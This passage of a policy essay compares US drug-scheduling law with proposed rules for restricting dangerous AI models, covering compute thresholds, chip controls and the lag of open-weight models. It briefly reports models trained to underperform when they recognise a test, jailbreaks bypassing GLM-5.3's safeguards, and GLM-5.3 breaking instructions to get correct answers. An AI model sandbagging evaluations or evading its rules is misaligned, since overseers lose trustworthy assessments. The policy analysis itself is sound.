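The drug GBL is somewhat like E. It has no effect by itself, but the body quickly converts it into the sedative GHB. In a case later heard by the Eleventh Circuit, the trial judge reasoned that nobody would swallow GBL except for the effects of GHB. That reasoning would justify covering E if its maker sold it together with the hacking tools, but not if E were sold alone, since people have many other reasons to use a general-purpose model. The bill from Sanders and Casar is broader, because it also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities.

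A rule that requires both lineage and capability protects the harmless models but does not cover D or E. For drugs this is a reasonable compromise, because Congress wrote the Act to catch people who were copying listed drugs, and the DEA can schedule an unrelated compound separately. But D can take over the same network that A can, even though its developer copied nothing, and a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe would fail if it stopped A and allowed D.

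The capability test can't replace the lineage test, because on its own it would be a general ban on an ability, with all the difficulties of testing every model on the market. Lineage can be established without running the model. It also gives people better warning, since someone who downloads A's weights knows where they came from.

An AI statute could therefore use lineage to decide who must submit a model for testing, and capability to decide whether the model stays restricted. Releasing a model built from A before the testing body had cleared it would be an offence. The contract translator would probably pass quickly, but the dangerous versions of B and C would not. D and E would need their own listing orders, and the agency could use its emergency power if either was about to spread. Juries would not have to decide whether two models are "substantially similar", but small developers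 would have to wait for a slow testing body.

The human-consumption condition should not carry over to AI. An equivalent rule might cover a near-copy only if its maker intended to offer it to users. That would exempt a system a company runs only in its own laboratory, where a superintelligence would presumably first appear. Safety researchers could register to work with near-copies, as scientists do with Schedule I drugs.

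### What a developer would have to know

If Congress copied the Analogue Act directly, prosecutors could prove guilt in either of the ways *McFadden* allows. A developer would be guilty if it knew the law restricted its model, even if it didn't know which listed model its own came from. The developer would also be guilty if it knew its model came from listed model A and could do what A does, even if it had never read the statute.

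B's maker would usually know that it came from A. But people rename and repackage open-weight models, so a hospital might fine-tune a copy of A under another name without realising it was A. C's maker might have bought training examples from a supplier without knowing that A had generated them. Either maker could also know exactly where its model came from but not know that it could break into a network, because nobody had tested for that. Under the rule in *Makkar*, prosecutors could not use proof of one kind of knowledge to establish the other.

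A developer might therefore choose not to test its model. Drug law partly addresses this problem through the doctrine of deliberate ignorance, which lets a jury treat someone who avoided learning an obvious fact as if he had known it. When a DEA agent asked Ritchie about people smoking his product, he replied that he sold it as incense or potpourri and did not want to know what they did with it. The Ninth Circuit held that the evidence was sufficient to instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance.

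A software company that skips an expensive hacking test is in a less clear position than Ritchie was. The company may sincerely think its model is harmless, and whether it is harmless isn't obvious until someone runs the test. A duty to submit derivatives for testing would work better, because prosecutors would need to prove only that the developer knew the model came from A and released it without clearance. A fine might be enough for a developer who should have checked the model's origin but didn't, with prison reserved for those who knew.

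The law should also treat people who ask for help better than it treated the shopkeepers in Oklahoma. A developer that gives its model to the testing body, and withholds release while it waits, should be safe from prosecution for what the test reveals. Otherwise its lawyers would probably advise it not to submit the model.

### When the company advertises the effect

The third clause of the drug definition covers effects that a seller merely claims. It helps prosecutors in cases against sellers like McFadden, who marketed his powders by comparing them to cocaine and crystal meth, because they can use the seller's own claims and need less pharmacological evidence.

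AI companies routinely advertise their models as nearly as good as human experts, or as equal to a rival's best product. If a claim could replace the capability test, the harmless version of C would become illegal as soon as its maker claimed it was as good as A. If a claim were enough on its own, with no test of capability or lineage, the statute would have the powdered sugar problem, and a start-up with a mediocre chatbot could commit a serious crime by exaggerating. Phrases such as "near-human" would be especially hard to judge because they don't specify a task or a human to compare with.

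Companies would soon change their advertising anyway. A developer could drop the boasts and label its model "not for hacking", much as Zencense labelled its packets. Congress's 2018 amendment would be worth copying, so that a disclaimer alone could not defeat other evidence of the model's purpose.

A claimed-effect clause is riskier still because it could penalize developers for publishing safety reports. A developer that publicly rates its own model as a serious cybersecurity risk is stating that the model has a dangerous ability, and regulators want companies to publish such warnings. If prosecutors could use the rating as a claimed effect, the most candid developers would be the easiest to convict. An AI law should exclude safety disclosures from the definition of a claim.

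Advertising could still help the agency decide what to test. The agency could require any company that markets its model as a match for A to submit it within a few days, whatever the model's lineage. That rule would cover D, whose developer has a strong commercial reason to mention the score.

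## Listing a whole class in advance

Under the Analogue Act, a jury decides whether a drug is too similar to a listed one only after somebody has sold it. Class-wide scheduling settles the question earlier by describing a family of chemical structures. Any substance that fits the description is in Schedule I from the day a chemist first makes it. The DEA did this on 6 February 2018, when it issued a temporary order covering all "fentanyl-related substances".

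### The order of February 2018

Fentanyl is a Schedule II painkiller roughly 100 times as potent as morphine, and chemists can alter its molecule in many places without losing the effect. According to a 2018 DEA notice in the Federal Register, the agency had issued eight temporary orders since 2015 against 17 fentanyl variants. Each time, manufacturers abroad switched to another variant, and traffickers sold it as an uncontrolled drug. The new variant was still illegal as an analogue, but prosecutors had more to prove. A DEA fact sheet links the 17 drugs to at least 492 fatal overdoses, counted in a limited number of jurisdictions.

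The 2018 order starts from fentanyl's structure and describes five kinds of change. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of them:

1. replacing the ring at the end of the molecule's tail (the phenethyl group) with any other single ring
2. attaching certain small chemical groups to that tail
3. attaching similar groups to the piperidine ring in the middle of the molecule
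4. replacing another ring, the aniline ring, with any single aromatic ring
5. replacing the N-propionyl group, a short carbon chain with an oxygen atom, with another group of the same general type

A chemist can combine these changes, so the class is very large. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), an official said about 4,800 members were chemically possible. The order excluded drugs already on a schedule and any that the FDA had approved or exempted for trials. The DEA also wrote the definition to exclude benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, the two inactive compounds it had listed by mistake in 1985, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). The DEA based the wording on a British definition in force since 1986.

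The DEA could not name most of the substances it was banning, and the order did not require it to. DEA (2019) listed the chemical names of five substances in the class, but this did not change their legal status.

The class order was also quick. The DEA issued it 92 days after writing to HHS on 6 November 2017. The fastest of the recent emergency listings described earlier took 254 days from the DEA's letter to HHS, and it covered three drugs. An agency that lists a class has to make one case instead of thousands, but it has to infer that most members are dangerous. The DEA reasoned that drugs with these structures act like fentanyl, so variants that nobody had yet sold would probably be dangerous too.

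### Why the agencies could not make it permanent

A permanent order needs the full eight-factor evaluation from HHS. In 2019 the DEA asked for evaluations of 16 individual members, and in February 2020, two days before the temporary order was due to expire, it asked for one covering the whole class.

HHS had completed 15 of the individual evaluations by March 2021, but it never produced one for the class. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, told Congress that a finding for the whole class was "not possible" because the class contained a vast number of hypothetical substances, the FDA had data on the effects and harms of fewer than 30, and some of the members scientists had studied did not act like opioids (Throckmorton (2021), in *The Overdose Crisis*).

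Testing the rest one at a time would have meant making thousands of drugs that nobody was selling. Without findings on each drug, a permanent order for the class could have failed in court, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its guide to legislative scheduling concludes that an act of Congress may be the only way to list such a large class permanently.

Congress extended the order until May 2021 through the *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act*, which also required the GAO to study the order's effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025), Congress extended the order ten times, so an emergency measure meant to last two years lasted more than seven.

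The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act) made the listing permanent in July 2025. The act copies the five changes almost word for word. The Attorney General may publish a list of known members, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not on the list.

### How many members are harmless?

All 15 substances that HHS evaluated were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. This is weaker evidence for the class rule than a random sample would give, because the DEA chose the 15 from drugs that forensic laboratories were already finding. Traffickers have no reason to keep selling a substance that has no effect, so street drugs are a biased sample of the class. Even if the 15 had been picked at random, finding no harmless ones would be statistically compatible with up to about 18% of the class being harmless, or some 870 of 4,800 substances.

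Officials knew of exceptions within the class. *The Overdose Crisis*, testimony from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), names mirfentanil, a member that has shown little potential for abuse, and AT-202, a possible painkiller that seems to lack some of the usual opioid side effects. NIDA warned that nobody can definitively predict a drug's abuse risk from its structure alone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites NIDA as acknowledging that some members are inert and that at least one may work like naloxone, which reverses overdoses. By late 2021 the FDA had reportedly studied 25 members, but Throckmorton's written testimony does not say how many were inactive.

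Later laboratory work makes the naloxone comparison more plausible. *Structural Determinants of μ‑Opioid Receptor Antagonism and Respiratory Liability in Phenylfentanyl Analogues* reports tests of new relatives of phenylfentanyl in animals that were also given morphine. 16 of the compounds blocked enough of morphine's painkilling effect to be tested next against fentanyl. Phenylfentanyl is in the class, but some of these relatives may not be.

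Some drugs with such structures have proved useful. The DEA had listed by name 31 fentanyl relatives that would otherwise have fitted the definition. Five of them are in Schedule II because doctors use them. One of the five is remifentanil, a short-acting painkiller for surgery, which would have started in Schedule I if the class rule had existed before its developers began work.

### What happened to new variants

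Supporters of the class order most often quote an 89% fall in police encounters with fentanyl relatives that the DEA had not listed by name. Forensic laboratories reported 7,058 encounters in 2016 and 2017, and 787 in 2018 and 2019.

Most of that drop came from a change in what the DEA was counting. Shortly before the class order, it listed 11 of these drugs individually, which removed them from the category. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Including those reports brings the total to 5,852, a fall of only 17%.

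The count of new variants is better evidence. The DEA identified 26 between January 2016 and January 2018 and 12 from then until the end of July 2020, a fall from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The later variants also spread less. Acryl fentanyl, one of the earlier variants, appeared in 2,149 reports, more than four times as many as all 12 later variants combined.

The GAO did not try to establish the cause. It had only two years of data after the order, and China, a major source of these drugs, imposed its own class-wide control in May 2019. Deterrence is still the most natural explanation, since the order removed the main reason to invent a variant. Overdose deaths kept rising under the order, as Representative Anna Eshoo pointed out at the 2021 hearing. Throckmorton attributed the rise to other factors, including the spread of illicit fentanyl itself. Whether dealers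 moved to other drugs is a separate question, which belongs with the evidence on whether listing works.

### Supporters, critics and the price of a mistake

Timothy Westlake, an emergency physician who describes himself as the policy's main architect, told Congress that it was meant to prevent new drugs, not to punish people. Westlake (2025) argued that nobody can die from a drug that no one has made, or go to prison for trafficking it. The enforcement record fits this account. Federal prosecutors had used the class rule in eight cases by December 2020. Courts sentenced two people for trafficking fentanyl-related substances in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020. Over the same two years, they sentenced 248 people for trafficking fentanyl analogues of all kinds.

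Prosecutors like the rule because it lets them avoid the dispute between chemists that led to opposite verdicts over XLR-11. They have to show that the substance fits the definition, but they no longer have to prove what it does in the body.

Critics object that a defendant could go to prison over a powder with no effect, and that the defence could not use its harmlessness to win an acquittal. The HALT Act applies mandatory minimum sentences to the class. Under the federal trafficking statute, 10 grams of a mixture containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue carries a sentence of at least five years, and 100 grams at least ten. More than 150 organisations opposed an earlier version of the bill in 2023. A 2025 letter that SSDP, a student group for drug reform, joined made the same objection about the potentially thousands of substances covered. Civil rights groups also told the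 GAO that the rule could worsen racial disparities in sentencing.

The small number of prosecutions weakens both the critics' prediction of mass punishment and the case for the minimum sentences. If the rule works mainly by removing the reason to make new variants, it doesn't need long prison terms for substances in the class that nobody has tested. The Biden administration's 2021 proposal would have listed the class without applying the minimums to it.

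That proposal also included a quick way to remove harmless members of the class. HHS would have concentrated on a drug's opioid activity and considered three other factors only as far as evidence existed. If it found that the drug had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedule V, the Justice Department would have had 90 days to remove it. The HALT Act has no such route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Removing a harmless member requires the ordinary procedure with all eight factors, which may be the first evaluation the drug has ever had. A rival bill, the SAFE Act, would have added quick removal and let courts resentence people convicted over a drug that officials later moved to another schedule or removed from control.

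Congress did make it easier to study the drugs. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can now begin work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the DEA, if the project has suitable federal funding or FDA clearance. This should help scientists find the harmless drugs in the class, but the law doesn't provide a faster way to get them off the list.

The agencies also disagreed about whether structure alone should define the class. HHS officials told the GAO that also requiring opioid activity would have kept inactive drugs out. DEA officials replied that nobody would then know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it. Congress had accepted that uncertainty in 2012, when it defined a class of synthetic cannabinoids by both structure and activity. A 2019 bill would have listed every drug that activates the same brain receptor as morphine,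 whatever its structure.

### Two laws that ban first

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines a class of drugs by their effect. The Act makes it a crime to produce, supply or import any substance that can affect mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, if the defendant knows or ought to know that people will probably take it for that effect. This definition alone would cover coffee and wine, so Parliament exempted caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, ordinary food and medicines. It also excluded drugs already controlled under older law. Possession for personal use is legal except in prison and similar institutions.

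In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because the defence argued that the gas was a medicine and therefore exempt from the ban. The Court of Appeal later ruled that canisters sold for fun were not medicines. Despite the ban on every psychoactive substance, the government still needed to list nitrous oxide by name. It made the gas a controlled drug in 2023, partly so that police could act against possession.

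The Home Office's 2018 review of the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act found that it had largely ended open sale, with more than 300 shops closing or no longer selling the drugs. Use among people aged 16 to 59 had fallen from 0.7% in the year before the Act to 0.4% in the year after, according to the national crime survey. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners, who were at greatest risk.

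New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 banned the sale of any recreational psychoactive product unless its manufacturer could show a regulator that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. Several dozen existing products received interim approval while the regulator set up its tests. After complaints about the shops selling these products and about their customers, Parliament cancelled every interim approval in May 2014. It also barred the regulator from relying on animal tests to approve a product, and manufacturers had no other accepted way to produce some of the safety data.

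No product has received full approval under New Zealand's licensing law. The health ministry's later review of the Act identified the animal-testing rule as a major barrier. The law works as a ban in practice because nobody can produce the proof that a licence requires.

A law that made AI developers prove low risk could also become a ban in practice. No evaluation can yet show that a highly capable system is safe, so even regulators who sincerely offered to license any system that passed could not approve one until researchers invented such an evaluation. Supporters of a superintelligence ban may want that result. If so, Congress should adopt a ban openly, because the New Zealand approach hides the decision in a rule about evidence.

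### Training compute as a class rule

AI law already has class rules. The EU sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and the Commission can add others through a separate designation procedure. American texts have mostly used 10²⁶, including President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, and the frontier AI laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Like the fentanyl definition, these thresholds cover things that nobody has made yet. The consequences are much milder, though, because the rules require reports, safety plans and tests but do not ban the model.

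Regulators like training compute because they can check it with arithmetic. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European threshold and below the American one. An inspector can check the answer against the hardware. If the developer used 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run should have taken about 52 days. A developer that reported a much smaller run would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. The data centre's owner and the electricity bill would provide independent evidence.

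A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. In a 2024 study for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a dangerous ability first takes *C* operations to train and the requirement halves every *h* months, the requirement falls to a threshold *T* after *h* × log₂(*C*/*T*) months.

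Suppose that model A, the network-hacking model from the discussion of near-copies, took 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The table uses the eight-month estimate.

| Time after A | Operations needed to match A | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 16 months | 1 × 10²⁶ | At the limit | Yes |
| 24 months | 5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 48 months | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

A model as dangerous as A would fall below the American threshold after 16 months and the European one after about 43. At the fastest rate in the range, these times are 10 and 27 months, and at the slowest, they are 28 and 75. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so the figure for hacking could differ. It also leaves out distillation and the effect of extra computing time per question.

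A substance that fits the fentanyl definition this year will fit it in 20 years, and its effect on the body will be the same. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. It also covers more harmless ones, because developers can afford larger training runs for ordinary products. Because the danger per operation varies, Biden's order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code.

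An agency could lower the general threshold as methods improve. To keep covering new models equal to A, it would have to cut the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ after two years. But the lower threshold would also cover older models that used that much compute less efficiently and can't do what A does. Like the inert fentanyls, they would be in the class because of how someone made them. This is a nuisance if membership only means taking a test, but a serious injustice if it means prison or the destruction of the model.

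### A class defined by capability

The other obvious class is every system with a listed capability, such as taking over the test network. This corresponds to the British definition by effect, or to the American bill on morphine-like drugs. Better training methods do not weaken this definition, because it covers any model that can do the task, whatever its size.

Defining a class of AI models by their abilities has the same problem that DEA officials raised about drug activity. A chemist can tell from a drawing whether a molecule fits the fentanyl definition, but nobody can tell from a training plan whether a model will be able to break into a network. Developers can forecast average performance from smaller runs and test partly trained versions, but particular abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. If a law forbade training a model with a given ability, an honest developer would not know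 whether a planned training run would be a crime.

A capability class would also need an exemption for defenders' hacking tools, much as Britain exempted medicines. The laughing gas trials suggest that litigation would start with a seller claiming that a general hacking tool was a defensive product.

### What a sound class rule needs

These cases suggest three tests for the feature that defines a class. The feature should correlate closely with danger, so that the law covers few harmless products and misses few dangerous ones. People should be able to check for it before they make or release a product. It should also be hard to avoid, ideally because the maker would have to give up whatever makes the product dangerous.

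| Defining feature | Tracks danger | Can be checked beforehand | Costly to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl's structure | Well for drugs seen on the street, unknown for most of the class | Yes, from a drawing | Yes within the fentanyl family, no for a seller who changes to another family |
| Training compute | Loosely, and less well each year | Yes, before training | At first, but less so as methods improve |
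| Capability | Best of the three, if the test resembles the real danger | Only once a partly trained model exists | Yes for an honest developer, but hiding an ability may be cheap |

As for the last entry, the only honest way for a developer to avoid a capability rule is to remove the ability, which is the purpose of the law. But a dishonest developer can train the model to do worse when it recognises the test. Drug makers can't do the equivalent, because a molecule behaves the same way in a police laboratory as it does elsewhere.

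Compute fails the first test too badly to justify a ban on its own, and capability fails the second. Because each does well on the test the other fails, a statute could use compute first and then capability. Anyone planning a run above a compute threshold would have to notify the testing body and let it examine the model during training. Officials would then restrict the model only if it showed a listed capability. The offence at the first stage would be failing to give notice, which is easy for developers to avoid and for prosecutors to prove. Severe penalties would apply only after a test had shown that the particular system was dangerous, so nobody would go to prison over a harmless model, the equivalent of an inert fentanyl variant.

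Congress should require by statute that the threshold fall over time. For example, it could have the agency reset the threshold every six months from published measurements, within limits that Congress sets. A falling threshold would still miss some distilled models and small specialised ones, so the agency would also need individual orders and the rule for derivative models.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations is closer to the HALT Act, since it would prohibit a whole class before anyone had tested its members. It would also be harder to correct. A registered chemist may make a little of a banned fentanyl and find that it is harmless, but nobody could lawfully train the model that would show the training ban was too broad. The only evidence would come from smaller models, which may not reveal what a larger one can do. Accepting that limitation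 is reasonable if a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, but harder to justify if the danger of very large models turns out to be ordinary.

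## Whether listing works: substitutes, copying, research and removal

After the DEA listed the whole fentanyl class in 2018, new fentanyl variants appeared less often. Traffickers could still switch to an opioid with a different structure, and some did. Nitazenes, painkillers first made in the 1950s and never approved as medicines, began to appear in American street drugs in 2019. The fentanyl definition does not cover them because they have a different chemical core.

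The DEA has been listing nitazenes a few at a time. According to its order in the Federal Register, it wrote to HHS about two more in March 2025 and put them in Schedule I 144 days later. By then another family, the orphines, was spreading. In July 2026 the DEA gave notice that it would list four of them, which forensic laboratories had reported 265 times in 21 states. One, cychlorphine, had appeared in 49 deaths. In December Louisiana's health department added six more synthetic opioids to the state's Schedule I by emergency rule, according to KEDM's *LDH adds six synthetic opioids to Schedule I controlled substances list* (2026).

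Synthetic cannabinoids have gone through even more generations. Congress listed a group of them in 2012, and sellers switched to others. In December 2025 the DEA was still extending emergency orders on newer ones, including 4F-MDMB-BUTICA and three others, according to the Federal Register.

It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. Nitazenes arrived soon after the American class order and in the same year as China's, which is consistent with dealers looking for something unlisted. But illicit fentanyl stayed widely available, so the new families did not simply replace a banned one. Measuring a listing's effect on drug use is even harder. The DEA usually acts when a drug is spreading, and its use might have fallen anyway. Users may also switch to a compound that laboratories can't yet identify, so a fall in reports of the listed drug is weak evidence that the listing reduced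 drug use.

Substitution would be easier with AI than with drugs. A drug dealer has to find a chemist and a new supplier, but a software company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September was three points behind the leading closed one on a benchmark index, at 60% of the price. Listing a model would therefore do little harm to a customer who wants contracts translated, but it would fail to stop one who wants to break into networks if the substitute can do that too.

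### Controlling the ingredients

The best evidence on restricting supply comes from methamphetamine. In mid-1995 the federal government shut down major suppliers of the chemicals that illegal laboratories needed to make it. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared the market before and after the shutdown.

| Measure | Change after the 1995 action |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
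| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | Down 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

So many measures changed at once that the closures are a convincing explanation. But the effect soon faded. According to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, prices had nearly returned to their old level within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months.

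A rough calculation suggests why supply recovered. If total sales fell as far as use among arrestees did, to 45% of the old level, while the price tripled, the remaining sellers took in 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 times as much money as before. Arrestees are not typical customers and the price peak was short, so the figure is only illustrative. But it is an example of what Lawrence and Pozen call the prohibition problem, in which sellers who get round a ban earn more because customers cut back by less than the price rises.

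Later controls on ingredients had less effect. Because many states restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine at different times, researchers could compare states that had acted with states that had not. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that the laws cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied stricter laws that required a prescription for the medicines. They conclude that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on methamphetamine prices and doubt that use would change much, because production may move out of state.

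*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that precursor controls in the Czech Republic, where most producers were small, did not clearly reduce poisonings, and that organised crime took a larger part in the trade. A British review of drug policy, *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, lists a few other sharp drops in supply, such as Australia's heroin shortage in 2000. All were temporary, and researchers don't know why those efforts or events worked when others failed.

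### Chips as the counterpart

Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the success of 1995 to a "highly concentrated input supply market" and warn that the result may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes this passage from their conclusion.

The most advanced chips are an input of that kind for AI. A handful of companies design and make them, and the strongest models need thousands of them in data centres that are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily. This is the best argument that a ban could work better on AI than on drugs. However, chips differ from cold medicine in several ways.

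| | Methamphetamine ingredients | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does production use them up? | Yes, in every batch | No, a chip works for years |
| How soon can new suppliers appear? | Within months in 1995, judging by prices | Probably years, since advanced chip factories are slow to build |
| Does each new copy of the product need more? | Yes | No, although running the copy takes some |
| Does the amount needed fall over time? | Not much | Yes, as training methods improve |

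Cutting off chip sales would therefore take effect slowly, because developers would still have the chips they had already bought, but the effect would last longer than the four months of 1995. An agency that needed quick results would have to control how data centres use the chips they already have.

Most chips, like most cold medicine, are used lawfully, so the practical policy is to track and license them. The Czech experience suggests that start-ups and universities would probably comply, while a government that wanted a forbidden model could evade the rules by building its own data centre or using a front company. Inspectors would also gain little from watching large data centres once a dangerous model was small enough to run elsewhere.

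### How soon a copy is free

Unlike a new dose of a drug, a new copy of a model requires no ingredients and nobody to make it. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

Even if nobody leaks a listed model, another company may soon publish the weights of one that is just as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by taking an open-weight model's benchmark score and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, so the delay has not shrunk steadily.

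For hacking, the delay seems to be longer. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A regulator may therefore have a little longer than 93 days. An agency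 that acted in 144 days, as the DEA did with the two nitazenes, would finish a month or two before an open-weight model caught up on hacking, by Barry's estimate. If it took 640 days, as the DEA did with bromazolam, open-weight models would have overtaken the model long before it was listed.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that restricting one company's model is pointless when free ones are so close behind. Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview partly counters this. The company gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone. The delay was useful because people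 repaired software during it, and a listing that only kept a model off the market for five months would have achieved much less.

### Enforcement after publication

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer enforce any safeguard. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time. The previous version refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

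An American agency could still order hosting sites to remove such a model, forbid cloud companies to run it and prosecute firms that sold access to it. Large models need expensive hardware, so these measures would stop much open commercial use, much as Britain's 2016 law closed the shops that sold psychoactive drugs. They would not reach a criminal who had kept a copy, or a server abroad.

If a published hacking model were listed, people who obey the law would lose it first, including defenders who use it to find flaws in their own systems. Listing could therefore make things worse on balance, unless defenders had something at least as good. The argument for listing is stronger when the danger comes from large-scale commercial use, because that is the use an agency can stop. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

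The agency cannot reach foreign developers, but they do not ignore safety altogether. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason. Persuading such companies to wait longer might do more than adding their models to an American list after release.

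### What Schedule I costs researchers

A Schedule I listing also restricts the people who study the drug. The DEA's August 2026 Federal Register order on the three kratom-related opioids applies to anyone who conducts research, teaches with the substances or analyses them chemically. Researchers need secure storage and detailed records as well as the special registration, and they can get samples only from registered suppliers.

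Congress eased some of this in the HALT Fentanyl Act. Besides the 30-day notification route for registered scientists, the Act lets someone already registered for Schedule I research continue working on a newly listed drug while the DEA considers their application, if they apply within 90 days. That doesn't help a scientist who has never held a Schedule I registration, or a company deciding whether to invest in the drug.

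The 2026 orphine order led to an unusually clear dispute over these drawbacks. The National Institute on Drug Abuse had funded the research that produced one of the four compounds, SR-17018. Its inventors wanted a painkiller that worked like morphine but interfered less with breathing. In morphine-tolerant mice, switching to SR-17018 restored morphine's effect and prevented withdrawal.

Two of SR-17018's inventors, Bohn and Bannister (2026), asked the DEA to drop it from the order or wait at least 180 days. They pointed out that only 2 of the 265 laboratory reports concerned their compound, and that all 49 deaths involved cychlorphine. The DEA had also cited online discussions of the drug without mentioning that many participants were using it to stop taking fentanyl or heroin. A federally funded early warning network had described the same pattern in November 2025. The DEA listed all four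 compounds anyway on 27 August, according to a statement from the drug reform group SSDP (Jaster, 2026, *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement*).

Bohn and Bannister have a financial interest as inventors on the patent. Their petition also cites a 2022 study that found some signs of addictive potential, and they accept that taking SR-17018 without supervision can be dangerous. Laboratories often miss new drugs, so two reports don't prove that hardly anyone was using it. Still, the DEA's published case against SR-17018 rested largely on evidence about related drugs. An order that banned retail sale but left research alone would have addressed most of the danger, but the CSA's emergency power doesn't allow one.

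The same conflict can arise in ordinary scheduling. Jaster protested in *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status* (September 2026) that one of the psychedelics the DEA proposed to list had an FDA designation meant to speed up promising medicines, in this case for postpartum depression. Gorsline reports in *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics* (2026) that the FDA had held a public hearing on the future use of psychedelics only a week before reports of the DEA's plans.

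### Studying a banned model

Safety researchers also depend on access to dangerous models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and caught it breaking its instructions to get correct answers. Anyone could have run such tests, because the weights were public. Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows. If the law banned possession of listed weights without exception, independent research would end on the models that worried officials most.

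The CSA approach would be to register researchers, but its safeguards are designed for thefts of limited quantities, and a single stolen copy of a model can be duplicated and distributed worldwide. For unpublished weights, it would be better for the agency to keep a copy on computers with no internet connection, where registered researchers could run experiments and take away only their results. They would have to wait for time on the machines, and other scientists would find it harder to check their work. But the registered researchers could still retrain the model or examine its internals, which most developers don't allow with their closed models.

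Once a model is public, the rule should require only notification, because making a university guard a file that criminals can download protects nobody.

### Why drugs stay on the schedules

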